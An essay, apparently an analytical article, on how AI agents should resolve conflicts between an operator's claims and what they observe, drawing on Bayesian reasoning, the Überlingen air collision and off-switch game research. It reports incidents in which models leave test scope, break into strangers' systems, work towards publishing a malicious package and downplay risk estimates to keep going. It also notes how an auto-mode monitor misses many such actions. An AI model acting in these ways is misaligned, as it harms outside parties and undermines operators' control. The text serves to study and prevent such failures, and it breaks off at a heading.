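An agent that believes it is in a simulation can dismiss any evidence that its environment is real by concluding that the simulation must be very realistic, as models did in some of the 2026 incidents. This reasoning is hard to refute because a perfect replica of a company would look exactly like the company. Every observation is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so no observation can change the odds between them.

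The replica is still not a good explanation, because a perfect replica should start with very low odds, and if observations can't change those odds, they stay low. An agent would be wrong to give the perfect replica all the confidence it had in simulations of every kind.

Suppose an agent is 98% sure that it is in a simulation. Suppose also that most simulations are modest, with a handful of machines and an invented company, and that perhaps one in a thousand is a full replica of a working business. The agent's initial probabilities are then about 97.9% for a modest simulation, 0.1% for a full replica and 2% for the real world. Next it finds years of consistent records and replies from many outside firms, which a modest simulation would contain once in 10,000 times. This nearly rules out a modest simulation. The real world is still 20 times more probable than a full replica, as it was at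 the start, so the agent should now be about 95% sure that the company is real. If it instead decides that it is in a very realistic simulation and stays at 98%, it has wrongly shifted the probability it gave modest simulations to full replicas, which are rare.

Observations therefore remain useful because they distinguish the real world from the simulations people actually make, even though none can rule out a perfect replica. Designers fake what the exercise requires and tend to leave out anything that takes a lot of work and serves no purpose, such as a decade of routine correspondence about parking. A sealed copy can't show events that happened after the run began. Other signs favour a simulation, such as network addresses that internet standards reserve for examples, a staff who all joined on the same day, or a secret file placed where a puzzle-setter would leave it. An agent that would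 count such flaws as evidence of a simulation must count their absence as evidence against one. If it can't name anything that would have changed its mind, it hasn't based its conclusion on what it observed.

The initial probability an agent gives to a replica should depend on how hard the replica would be to make and who would want one. An engineer can copy an entire live database with a few commands and often has good reason to, so copying is an ordinary explanation for realistic orders. Copying a whole company, with its suppliers, customers and daily business, takes far more work, and an operator who had done that work would have reason to mention it. AI has made convincing web pages and documents easy to produce, so a polished website is now weaker evidence of a real company, but it is still difficult to keep thousands of such details consistent with one another and with the outside world.

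### The collision over Überlingen

Aviation has faced a similar conflict between what a remote authority says and what an onboard instrument shows. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on the two planes. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

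Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. A single controller in Zurich was handling them while working at two screens, with a visual conflict alert switched off and telephone lines out of service. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Just as he finished speaking, their collision-avoidance instrument issued an instruction to climb. These instruments coordinate between aircraft, and the cargo crew had received an instruction to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out the instruction to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The cargo crew followed their instrument, so both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet.

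The controller repeated his order seven seconds after the instrument's first advice. According to BFU, the pilots took this as further confirmation. But he repeated it only because they had not acknowledged the first order, and he still knew nothing about the instrument's advice, so the repetition should have added almost nothing. He also told them that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when the copilot could see it on the left. In Fricker's terms, this was a sign that the controller was not competent on the question.

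The captain's choice was understandable. His operating manual called air traffic control the most important means of avoiding collisions, though another passage prohibited manoeuvres against the instrument's advice. The BFU thought he may have expected a great deal of the controllers, had reservations about the instrument, or not known that it would give the other crew complementary advice. The BFU also found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

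Three months after the accident, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow the instrument, regardless of what a controller said before, during or after the instrument's advice. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gave the instrument precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that the instrument comes first, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on the pilots' site Code7700.

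The case against unconditional deference applies quite well to agents. The controller had general authority over the airspace, but he knew less than the people he was directing because his screen could not show the cargo plane's descent until it next updated, eight seconds before the collision. An operator who described a network last week may likewise know less about its current state than the agent working in it. The manual's ranking of controllers above the instrument, like an instruction hierarchy, gave the crew a reason to obey but did not make the controller right.

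Yet under the rule that followed, pilots must obey the instrument rather than weigh the evidence. The BFU insisted that they do so without delay, because the instrument intervenes only when other safeguards have failed and the crew has no better basis for a decision. It also objected to pilots using the instrument's display to form their own picture of the traffic. The reform replaced one authority with another and left pilots less room for judgment. That suits a certified device with a single function, but most of what an agent finds in its environment is less reliable, and a stranger may have written some of it. Agents also usually have time to check again, whereas the Russian crew had 36 seconds and could not stop in mid-air.

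Operators could adopt the reform more directly by naming in advance a check that overrides their own description. A prompt might tell the agent to test for an outside connection before it starts and to treat a positive result as correct whatever else the prompt says. The agent would then follow both the evidence and its instructions, without having to judge how far to trust either.

### An agent that has reason to doubt itself

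An agent's own fallibility is the most serious difficulty for the evidence view. In "Higher-Order Evidence" (2010), the philosopher David Christensen describes a doctor who diagnoses a patient, prescribes treatment, and then learns from a nurse that she herself has been awake for 36 hours. Doctors in that state make mistakes, so she should lose confidence in her diagnosis until she has rechecked it, even though the news isn't about the patient and even if her original reasoning was faultless. Christensen calls such information higher-order evidence, because it concerns how well someone has handled the evidence. The doctor can't dismiss it by pointing out how convincing her diagnosis looks, since a wrong diagnosis would probably look convincing to a tired doctor too.

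Agents have plenty of evidence that their own reasoning can go wrong. Their knowledge is out of date, planted text can mislead them, and training may have given them habits that they can't detect. Suppose there is a one in five chance that an agent's reasoning has gone wrong in a way that would make it conclude "this database is live" whatever the facts. It would then reach that conclusion at least a fifth of the time when the database is a staging copy, so it can be at most five times as likely to reach it when the database is live. By Bayes' rule, an agent that started out 2% sure the database was live and takes this into account can't end up more than about 9% sure, however overwhelming the evidence seems to it.

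This is a strong argument against trusting long chains of inference, but it doesn't by itself justify deferring to the operator. The same doubt applies to every conclusion the agent reaches this way, including "this is only a realistic simulation" and "the operator must have known about these orders." An agent that doubts its reasoning only when it disagrees with its operator is in effect deferring.

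The discount is also smaller for conclusions that need little reasoning. An agent is far less likely to err when comparing the server's name in the connection settings with the name of the live server than when judging whether a thousand addresses look authentic. If the chance of a confused reading falls from one in five to one in 100, the ceiling rises from 9% to 67%. Christensen's doctor can also repeat a blood test or ask a colleague who has slept. A colleague helps only by judging independently, so an agent gains little from asking another copy of the same model that has read the same misleading file.

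Self-doubt matters just as much when the evidence suggests that a limit is unnecessary. An agent told that a database is live and that it must delete nothing may find "Test User" on every record and conclude that the data are worthless. If it had the same one-in-five chance of reaching that conclusion regardless of the facts, and began 98% sure that the operator was right, it should again be at most 9% sure of its conclusion. Bayes' rule treats the two conclusions alike, so an agent that acts on one more readily than the other needs a reason beyond the probabilities, which could be the consequences of acting wrongly.

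## The case for letting evidence tighten limits but never loosen them

Under the one-way rule, an agent loses the operator's permission to delete records if it finds signs that they are real, but it must still obey a ban on deleting them even if it finds equally strong signs that they are worthless. The main argument for this rule is that the two mistakes differ greatly in how much harm they do.

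### What a mistake costs

Suppose that in the staging-database case a correct deletion is worth 1, deleting live data costs 1,000, and leaving the records alone costs nothing. If p is the probability that the database is live, the expected value of deleting is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000

This is positive only when p is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If an agent has watched the new orders arrive and puts the chance that the database is live at 17%, deleting has an expected value of about −169. The agent should therefore hold back, even though it still thinks the operator is probably right. Similarly, a careful person checks a gun that a friend has just called unloaded, without thinking the friend is lying.

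Before it saw any orders, the agent put the chance that the database was live at 2%, which is already twenty times the threshold. An agent that took these figures literally would never delete anything on an operator's word alone, but it can often check. If connection settings that name the staging server are 100 times less likely when the database is live, reading them cuts the 2% to about 0.02%, and the agent can go ahead. The same reading cuts 17% only to about 0.2%, which is still above the threshold, so an agent that has seen the orders needs further reassurance.

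If the operator keeps a recent backup, the loss from deleting live data might be only 20 rather than 1,000. The threshold then rises to nearly 5%, so the agent should delete if the chance that the data is live is 2%, but hold back if it is 17%. With these probabilities, the orders alone change the right decision only when the loss from a wrong deletion is between about five and 49 times the gain from a correct one. If the loss is larger than that, the agent should check before deleting, even if it has seen nothing odd.

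In the reverse case, where the operator forbids deletion and every customer turns out to be called "Test User", the agent starts out 98% sure that the data are live. With a loss of 1,000, deleting still makes sense only if the chance that the data are live is below 0.1%. To get there, the agent would need evidence 49,000 times more probable if the data are dummies than if they are live. It would also have to mistakenly reach such conclusions less than once in 49,000 times, and nobody has shown that any agent reasons that reliably.

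Because wrongly loosening a limit can do harm, the evidence for loosening it would have to be so strong that an agent which never acts on such evidence will almost always be right. That alone doesn't quite justify "never", but the operator may also have reasons the agent hasn't seen. If someone needs the dummy records for a demonstration the next morning, deleting them would do harm even though the agent was right about the data. And an operator who wants to remove the limit can do so with one sentence.

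A flat ban also prevents the agent from justifying an action by lowering its estimate of the risk. Anthropic replayed the most serious of the incidents it disclosed, in which Claude Mythos 5 worked towards publishing a malicious software package. Researchers interrupted the model and asked how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5%. They reminded it that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was continuing. The model called its 5% a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. Even at 1%, continuing would be justified only if the possible harm was less than 99 times the benefit.

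The model also argued that its next step, registering a throwaway account, wasn't the harmful act. But the account was for publishing the package, and in the original run the model eventually published one. An agent has to weigh the whole plan, because if it applies its threshold to each small step separately, it can assemble everything it needs for a harmful act before the threshold stops it.

### When holding back is costly

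The calculation so far assumes that waiting is free. If holding back costs w whatever the facts turn out to be, the agent should delete when

p < (1 + w) / 1,001

Suppose the database shares a disk with the company's booking system, the disk will be full within the hour, and a booking failure would cost 200. The threshold for holding back rises to about 20%, so an agent that puts the chance that the database is live at 17% should delete it. An agent that follows the one-way rule will let the bookings fail instead, unless it finds a less drastic step that the operator's permission covers, such as compressing the old records. The argument from costs therefore supports the rule only where the agent can hold back without doing much harm.

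Obeying a constraint can do damage too. Suppose an operator forbids an agent at a waterworks to stop a pump, because the tank it fills has an overflow drain. The agent's sensors then show the room below flooding. Stopping it would mean loosening the constraint, so a strict ban on loosening would keep the pump running despite the evidence of danger. A general exception for emergencies would leave the agent to judge what counts as one, and anyone who could fake a sensor reading could trigger it. Operators would do better to write the exception themselves, by stating what the agent may do if the room floods.

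In everyday use, caution mostly does harm through many small failures to finish the job. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, a legitimate obstacle made early versions of some training tasks impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazier. Anthropic also trained a version without them and with a penalty for needless questions. Employees found that version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake, and no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness.

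### Stakes and what an agent may rely on

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether the stakes of being wrong affect what a person knows. Jason Stanley argues in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that they do. In one of his examples, Hannah plans to deposit her wages on a Friday, sees a long queue, and considers coming back on Saturday, because she remembers the bank being open on Saturdays. She seems to know that the bank will be open if little depends on the deposit, but not if a bill is due and her account is nearly empty, even though her memory is just as good and the bank will in fact be open.

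Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, reach the same conclusion by a short argument. If you know something, you can rely on it. Whether your evidence is good enough to rely on something can vary with the stakes, so whether you know it can vary with them too. They accept this reluctantly, to keep the link between knowing and relying, and would give up the conclusion if someone could adequately defend the view that knowledge requires certainty.

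If this view is right, a claim can be good enough for one action and not for another. An agent that is 98% sure a database is a staging copy can rely on that when deciding which table to count first, but not when it is about to erase a table. The danger is that the agent settles the question during the harmless part of a task and then treats the answer as established. Agents are prone to this because their early conclusions stay in the record they work from at every later step.

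Some philosophers would rather not say that whether a person knows something depends on the stakes. McGrath (2018), in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, explores a way to avoid saying so while granting that anything a person knows is warranted enough to serve as a reason for action. Both versions of the proposal appeal to defeaters. High stakes may take away an agent's knowledge that the database is a staging copy, or leave the knowledge intact but stop it from serving as a reason to delete. The agent doesn't have to settle which is right, because it should leave the records alone in either case.

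Fantl and McGrath also claim only that higher stakes make knowing harder in some pairs of cases, not in all. Their critics, Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne, had raised cases in which waiting becomes more of a burden. In one, Jones doesn't know whether the bank opens on Saturday, and then learns that queueing on Friday would make him miss his son's birthday party. Going on Saturday may now be the better gamble, but it would be bizarre to say that he learned the bank's opening hours from the party invitation. Fantl and McGrath reply that the invitation doesn't entitle Jones to rely on the bank being open either. He can't, for instance, feel relieved that he needn't check further.

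The agent with the full disk is in Jones's position. The deadline may make deletion the best gamble, but it doesn't support the operator's claim that the data are dummies. An agent that goes ahead should therefore save what it can first, delete only as much as it must, and tell the operator that it was guessing.

### What Claude's constitution asks for

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out and explain the values it wants its Claude models to have, contains rules close to this view. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to take care before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard does not apply, and to scrutinise requests that unlock behaviour more than requests that restrict it.

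The passage on unreal situations deals with a conclusion that would free an agent from a limit. The passage on scrutiny concerns what people ask for, so applying it to what an agent observes, such as a table full of "Test User" records, extends it. But it bears directly on operator claims that work as permissions. Even before seeing any contrary evidence, an agent that followed the spirit of the passage would examine "This is a simulation," which removes a reason for restraint, more closely than "This system is live," which supplies one.

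Neither passage is a flat ban. Requiring care and scrutiny still allows overwhelming evidence to loosen a limit, so the constitution is closer to the argument from consequences, which sets a very high bar, than to an absolute "never". Anthropic went somewhat further when it assessed the incidents. It had found that models in training excused reckless acts, such as paying with a colleague's card, because the website was fake. The models were right about the website, but Anthropic still called it concerning to infer that aggressive acts are acceptable in a simulation, especially since models may not be able to tell reliably whether their environment is real. OpenAI's rule that side effects count as real, even when someone describes the task as a simulation, is stricter but narrower.

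### Planted signs of danger

The one-way rule makes it easier for strangers to stop an agent's work by planting false signs of danger. When the threshold is 0.1%, the signs don't have to be very convincing. One reply is that an attacker gains little, since the work only pauses until the operator sorts it out.

That reply fails for agents that protect something. Suppose a bank lets an agent freeze accounts that show signs of fraud. A thief writes in one account's file that freezing the account would leave a hospital's nurses unpaid. If the agent then decides not to freeze it, the thief gets the money.

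A better reply is that the one-way rule lets evidence withdraw a permission, and a note like this is hardly evidence. A thief would write it at least as readily as an honest colleague would, so it should barely change the agent's view. Years of regular payments to 300 people would be much harder to plant. Holding back also does more harm when the agent is guarding something, so stopping it takes stronger evidence. An agent remains easy to stop only when it is about to do something destructive that could wait, which is when a false alarm does the least harm.

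### Changes with no clear direction

In some conflicts, neither option is a tighter limit than the other. Suppose an operator tells an agent to overwrite server B with the data on server A, saying that A has the current version, but the timestamps suggest that B's data are newer. Copying from B to A instead would be a different act, neither more nor less cautious than the order, and it would overwrite the current data if the timestamps are misleading.

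A defender of the rule can handle this case by treating the operator's instructions as a set of permitted actions. Evidence may remove actions from the set but never add any. The timestamps rule out copying from A to B, and the operator never permitted copying from B to A, so the agent copies nothing and reports the problem.

The same definition covers cases in which doing less loosens a limit. An operator who writes "Back up the table before every change" permits only changes made with a backup. An agent that decides the table holds dummy data and skips the backup does less work than the operator asked, but it makes a change the operator did not permit.

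Under this definition, the agent still has to work out what the set contains. If an operator says a file gives amounts in dollars, and they are plainly in thousands of dollars, an agent that has to report the total should convert them and mention that it did. Nobody would call this breaking a limit, because it serves the operator's obvious purpose. In the two-server case, copying from B to A also seems to serve the operator's obvious purpose, which was to keep the newer data. The better reason for treating the cases differently is that a wrong copy may destroy the only good version, whereas anyone can correct a wrong total.

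Sometimes evidence shows that none of an agent's permitted actions is safe. For example, an agent halfway through moving a company's data may find that the new system is faulty after it has shut down the old one. Letting evidence only tighten limits doesn't settle whether to continue, go back or stop, so the agent has to compare how bad the outcomes of each option could be and how likely they are.

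### Security tests

AI developers and government institutes measure dangerous skills by having models break into mock networks. An agent that took every mock company for a real one and refused to attack would be useless for this work and would look less capable than it is.

However, an agent can run most of these tests without believing that the target is fake, as long as it has permission. Professional security testers break into real companies' systems under contracts that state which systems they may touch. Likewise, an agent whose operator has named a target can treat it as real and still attack it. The one-way rule then restrains the agent only when it starts to go beyond that target.

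Testers have good reason to want that restraint. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Evidence that access is not permitted can also restrain a model when evidence that the target is real does not. In replays of another incident, Anthropic found that a record showing the target to be a long-established business made no difference to Claude Opus 4.7, but a banner on the target's own system saying that access was not permitted mostly kept the model away.

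No operator can authorise an attack on a city's water supply, so testing whether a model can carry one out depends on the model accepting that the supply is fake. Testers could use a version of the model trained to accept such claims and keep it inside a sealed environment. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. In an environment that met this standard, a model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation would hurt nobody. But Anthropic mistakenly thought that its own tests were cut off from the internet, so the safety of a model that accepts such claims depends on testers knowing whether the environment is really sealed.

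## The case for stopping to consult

A pharmacist who receives a prescription for ten times the usual dose calls the doctor before filling it or changing the dose, because the doctor may have a good reason for the dose or may have misplaced a decimal point. On the consulting view, an agent should likewise ask its operator when the operator's claim conflicts with what it observes, and continue with harmless work while it waits for an answer.

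Asking is also useful when the evidence suggests a limit is pointless. Under the one-way rule, an agent that finds "Test User" on every record can't lift a ban on deleting them, but it can ask the operator to.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the formal argument for asking, using a model of a robot with an off switch. The robot can act immediately without human oversight, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to decide whether it may proceed. Its goal is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain how good the action would be.

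Let U be the action's value to the human, and let switching off be worth 0. A rational human who knows U lets the robot proceed when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Writing E for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, weighted by probability, the choices are worth:

- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

The larger of U and 0 is never less than either one, so waiting is worth at least as much as either alternative. It is worth strictly more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if the robot is nearly certain its plan is good.

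The robot in this game is unsure what the human wants, while an agent with a suspicious database is unsure about a fact. The argument still applies because it concerns only the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot which knew exactly what the human wanted could make a disastrous choice if it lacked a fact the human had.

In the staging-database case, suppose there is a 17% chance that the database is live, and that deleting the records is worth 1 if it isn't and −1,000 if it is. Deleting is then worth about −169 on average, and leaving the records alone is worth 0. An operator who knows whether the database is live would approve the deletion in the 83% of cases where it is harmless and refuse it in the rest, so asking is worth 0.83, minus the value of the time it takes. Asking is still better for a much more confident agent. If the chance that the database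 is live were only 0.05%, deleting would be worth about 0.5 and asking about 1, before subtracting the value of that time.

All this depends on the human's answer reflecting the facts. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth only a fraction of E[U], and the robot would do at least as well by deciding itself.

### Operators who repeat their mistake

An operator who has mistaken a live database for a copy doesn't know the value of deleting its records. Suppose this operator approves every harmless deletion, but also wrongly approves the deletion of live data with probability e. Asking and then obeying the answer is worth

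0.83 − 170e

This falls below 0, the value of stopping, once e exceeds about 0.5%. If the operator wrongly approves one live deletion in ten, asking is worth about −16. That is far better than deleting without asking, because the operator still catches most of the mistakes, but worse than stopping.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for human error. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. In their analysis, a robot gains more by waiting for permission when it is less sure of the action's value and when the human's choices follow that value more closely. A robot that trusts its own judgment over the human's won't wait. It switches itself off if it expects the action to be harmful and goes ahead if it expects the action to be good. An agent that has convinced itself it is in a simulation is in the same position as a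 robot that expects the action to be good, so it may see no point in asking.

Their model of human error is also too optimistic for the staging case, because it assumes that people mostly make wrong choices when little is at stake. An operator who wrongly believes the data are dummies will approve the deletion as readily when ten thousand customers could lose their order histories as when ten could. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human error and criticises the original assumptions as typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends it to players who see only part of the situation, which is closer to the position of an operator who can't see the new orders arriving.

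A bare request for confirmation does not correct an operator's false belief. "Please confirm that I should delete the old orders" invites the operator to repeat what they already think. If an operator would approve 95% of deletions from a live database when asked this way, a yes lowers the chance that the database is live from 17% to only about 16%. The air traffic controller in the Überlingen collision likewise repeated his order without having learned anything new.

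The agent should therefore report its evidence. It could write that the operator described a staging copy, but new orders with what look like real payment references are arriving every few seconds, and ask whether anyone is replaying recorded traffic. An operator who set up a replay can say so at once, and one who didn't has a reason to investigate. If reporting the evidence cuts wrong approvals to one in 1,000, asking is worth 0.66.

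It helps to run quick checks before asking the operator. Once checking the connection settings has lowered the chance that the database is live to about 0.2%, asking is better than stopping unless the operator would wrongly approve nearly half of all deletions of live databases. The agent should report the result of the check, even though it weakens the agent's suspicion that the database is live.

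An agent can also treat the operator's answer as further evidence instead of obeying it automatically. Suppose the operator would wrongly approve 1 in 20 requests to delete a live database. A yes then lowers the chance that the database is live from 17% to about 1%, which is still ten times the threshold for deleting. If the agent holds back after a yes, it loses only the time spent asking, though it will exasperate an operator who was right. It can reduce the annoyance by saying what evidence would settle the question, such as the live server's address, which it could compare with its own settings.

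When a target in a security exercise may belong to someone else, the operator can confirm that the owner agreed to take part, but can't agree on the owner's behalf.

### When a robot's own judgment beats obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders from a human who knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot sees the orders but not the preferences behind them. If it obeys blindly, it can't do better than the human's own choices. If it infers what the human wants from the orders and acts on that, it does at least as well on average in every round, and better overall unless the human never makes a mistake.

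To gain this advantage, the robot must sometimes disobey. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that serve the human's preferences. The robot can gain more in the long run by second-guessing an erratic human, but it also learns more slowly, because erratic orders are weaker evidence of what the human wants.

The advantage can disappear if the robot has the wrong model of the human. In their standard simulation, Milli and colleagues had the robot choose among ten actions, each with ten features that the human might care about. A robot whose model left out some of these features disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. When the model instead included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the true model, but still did better than the blindly obedient one.

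An agent cleaning up a database might wrongly assume that the operator cares only about disk space and real customers. It will then see no reason to keep dummy records that a colleague needs for a demonstration, and an order to keep them will look like a mistake.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. One of their methods infers the preferences that make the human's orders most probable, and a robot using it should follow almost any first order. They therefore have the robot obey its first ten orders and check, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its first. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this check improved the robot's results when features were missing and did not worsen its later results when none were. Similarly,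 an agent that repeatedly can't make sense of its operator's wishes could take this as a sign that it has misunderstood the job, and ask.

But the human in this model never has a false belief about the world, whereas an operator who makes a wrong claim often does. An agent that applied the method to an order to delete real customers' records would take the order as evidence that the operator wants those records gone. Further orders from the same misinformed operator would make it more confident of this. Asking about the facts lets the agent tell an operator who wants real records deleted from one who has the wrong database in mind.

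Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience, because a robot's picture of what people want is likely to be wrong. The same reason applies to agents. In the staging case, however, obeying means deleting the records even if the operator is mistaken. Asking first helps the agent avoid acting on either its own misunderstanding or the operator's.

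### Giving agents a way out

Consulting requires somebody to answer, or at least an accepted way to stop. The models in the incidents Anthropic disclosed had neither. Their runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no messages from a human.

In one incident, a research model lost its target machine partway through a task because the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model went looking for it and ended up breaking into a stranger's system. Anthropic later replayed the run with an extra instruction saying that the model could end the task with a command, without penalty, if it believed a failure in its environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid justification. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered its target was gone, and within ten turns in 40% of replays that started later, when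 it was debating whether the internet it had reached was real.

The drop from 100% to 40% may mean that an exit works best before an agent has found another way to continue. But the instruction also fits the first situation better than the second. A dead target clearly makes the task impossible. An internet connection that might be real is a reason to doubt the operator's description, but a model that thinks it can still find the hidden data may not believe its task is impossible. Operators could word the exit more broadly to also cover an agent that can finish the task but doubts what it has been told about it.

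In separate replays, Anthropic showed the research model only unambiguous evidence that the systems it had reached were real. The model never engaged them, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. Anthropic thinks that a model with a strong drive to finish and no way to abort is prone to mistake a real system for a simulated one. Convincing such an agent that one target is real may only lead it to look for another.

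An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and issued an abort command, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information.

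Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the others, largely because the model kept trying to stop. But the model first tried to quit because it couldn't succeed, not because it might harm someone. It never questioned in its written reasoning whether it was allowed to attack the systems it had found. A working exit would probably have prevented the harm anyway, so exits can protect outsiders even from an agent that has misjudged its situation. An agent whose exit fails should still stop taking risky steps, because a broken abort command doesn't give it permission to do more.

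In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. It also bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the company means it to guide model development in 2027 and beyond.

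The rule on failing would help an agent that can finish its task only by ignoring a constraint. It helps less when the operator has given a permission because of a mistake. Deleting the records in the staging database doesn't work around any rule, because the operator ordered it. Likewise, an agent told only that it has no internet access could argue that using an open connection doesn't break any rule. These cases need a further instruction to stop when the agent finds that a permission may rest on a false claim.

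### When nobody answers

Many agents work overnight or in automated runs that nobody is watching, so their questions may go unanswered. If the work can wait, asking and getting no answer leaves the agent no worse off than stopping without asking. The agent should ask as early as possible when the work can't wait.

In the nearly full disk case, where a booking failure is valued at −200, deleting without asking is worth about −169 and holding back is worth −200. If an informed operator answers in time, the expected value rises to about −33, because the bookings then fail only if the data are live. With an even chance of a timely answer, asking first and deleting at the deadline if nobody replies is worth about −101.

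The agent may delete at the deadline only because the operator had already ordered the deletion. An agent that wants to do something outside its instructions can't go ahead just because it asked and nobody replied within an hour. Operators can spare agents this risk by stating in advance what to do if their description proves wrong and nobody answers.

The agent also needs a channel that strangers can't write to. If it emails an address it found on the machine, its question may reach someone the operator never meant to involve, and the reply may come from an attacker.

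### Agents that ask too often

Frequent questions also make agents less useful. Anthropic employees preferred the version of Mythos 5 trained with a penalty for needless questions, but this is only weak evidence, because that version's training also left out the impossible tasks.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how bad a mistake would be. If asking an informed operator means a loss of 0.2, an agent should ask about the staging database whenever the chance that it is live is between 0.02% and 80%. If the worst outcome were a loss of 2, such as a badly laid-out document that someone has to fix, the range would shrink to 10% to 80%. An agent that was 98% sure of the operator's claim should then proceed without asking.

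Too many questions can also make the answers worse. An operator who receives fifty a day may start approving them without reading them. If this raises wrong approvals of live deletions from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the value of asking about the staging database falls from 0.66 to about −2.6. Agents should therefore save their questions for steps that are hard to undo and for doubts they can't resolve by looking.

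Stopping to consult requires agents to recognise when they need to ask. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents incomplete descriptions of software problems. The agents did significantly better when they could get the missing details from a user, but they struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones. The models in the study are now old. A false claim may also be harder to notice than a missing detail, because a prompt that contains a false claim can look complete.

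A separate program can make some of these decisions for the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that judges each action before the agent takes it, unless the user has already allowed that kind of action. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, it asks the user whether to approve the next step. When Anthropic ran it on records of the incidents, it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary security exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow. The research model had debated whether its surroundings were real for about 50,000 tokens (word fragments), so it could have asked about this long before its actions looked suspicious.

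## Which is more often wrong, the operator or the environment

How readily an agent should doubt its operator depends partly on how often operators are wrong and how often environments are misleading. No good general figure exists for either. There is better evidence on how each goes wrong, and it suggests that which is more often wrong depends on the kind of claim and the kind of observation.

### Honest mistakes

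The best-documented operator mistake came to light after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own cybersecurity tests two days later for runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. It later noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts from machines that were also online, and it found a fourth incident in those transcripts, a single run from January 2026.

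Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to security, training runs and the logs of agents working under other agents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic was looking for harm, so six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, isn't the rate at which operators' claims are false. If a prompt wrongly said there was no internet access and the model finished its exercise without going online, the run doesn't count as an incident. The 481 million transcripts are an even worse basis for a rate, because they cover many kinds of work in which a prompt may have said nothing about the internet.

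The mistakes also weren't independent. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside firm, Irregular, so a single misunderstanding could make the same sentence false in run after run. At a company with a different supplier, the frequency of this mistake could be anywhere from never to every time.

Even a reliable error rate would be of limited use to an agent that has already seen something odd, because the agent is no longer in a typical run. Suppose "you have no internet access" is false in only one run in 10,000. Suppose also that an online agent can always load a fresh outside page, while an offline agent would see a convincing imitation of such a page in only one run in a million. An agent that loads what looks like a fresh outside page should then be about 99% sure that the claim is false.

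How long the mistake lasted is more informative than how many runs it affected. The earliest incident dates from January, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. Once Anthropic started looking, it found the first three incidents within a day. The claim went uncorrected for months because nobody tested it, although it was easy to test. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that someone has verified a statement just because it has been in the operator's prompts for a long time.

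### Operators who lie

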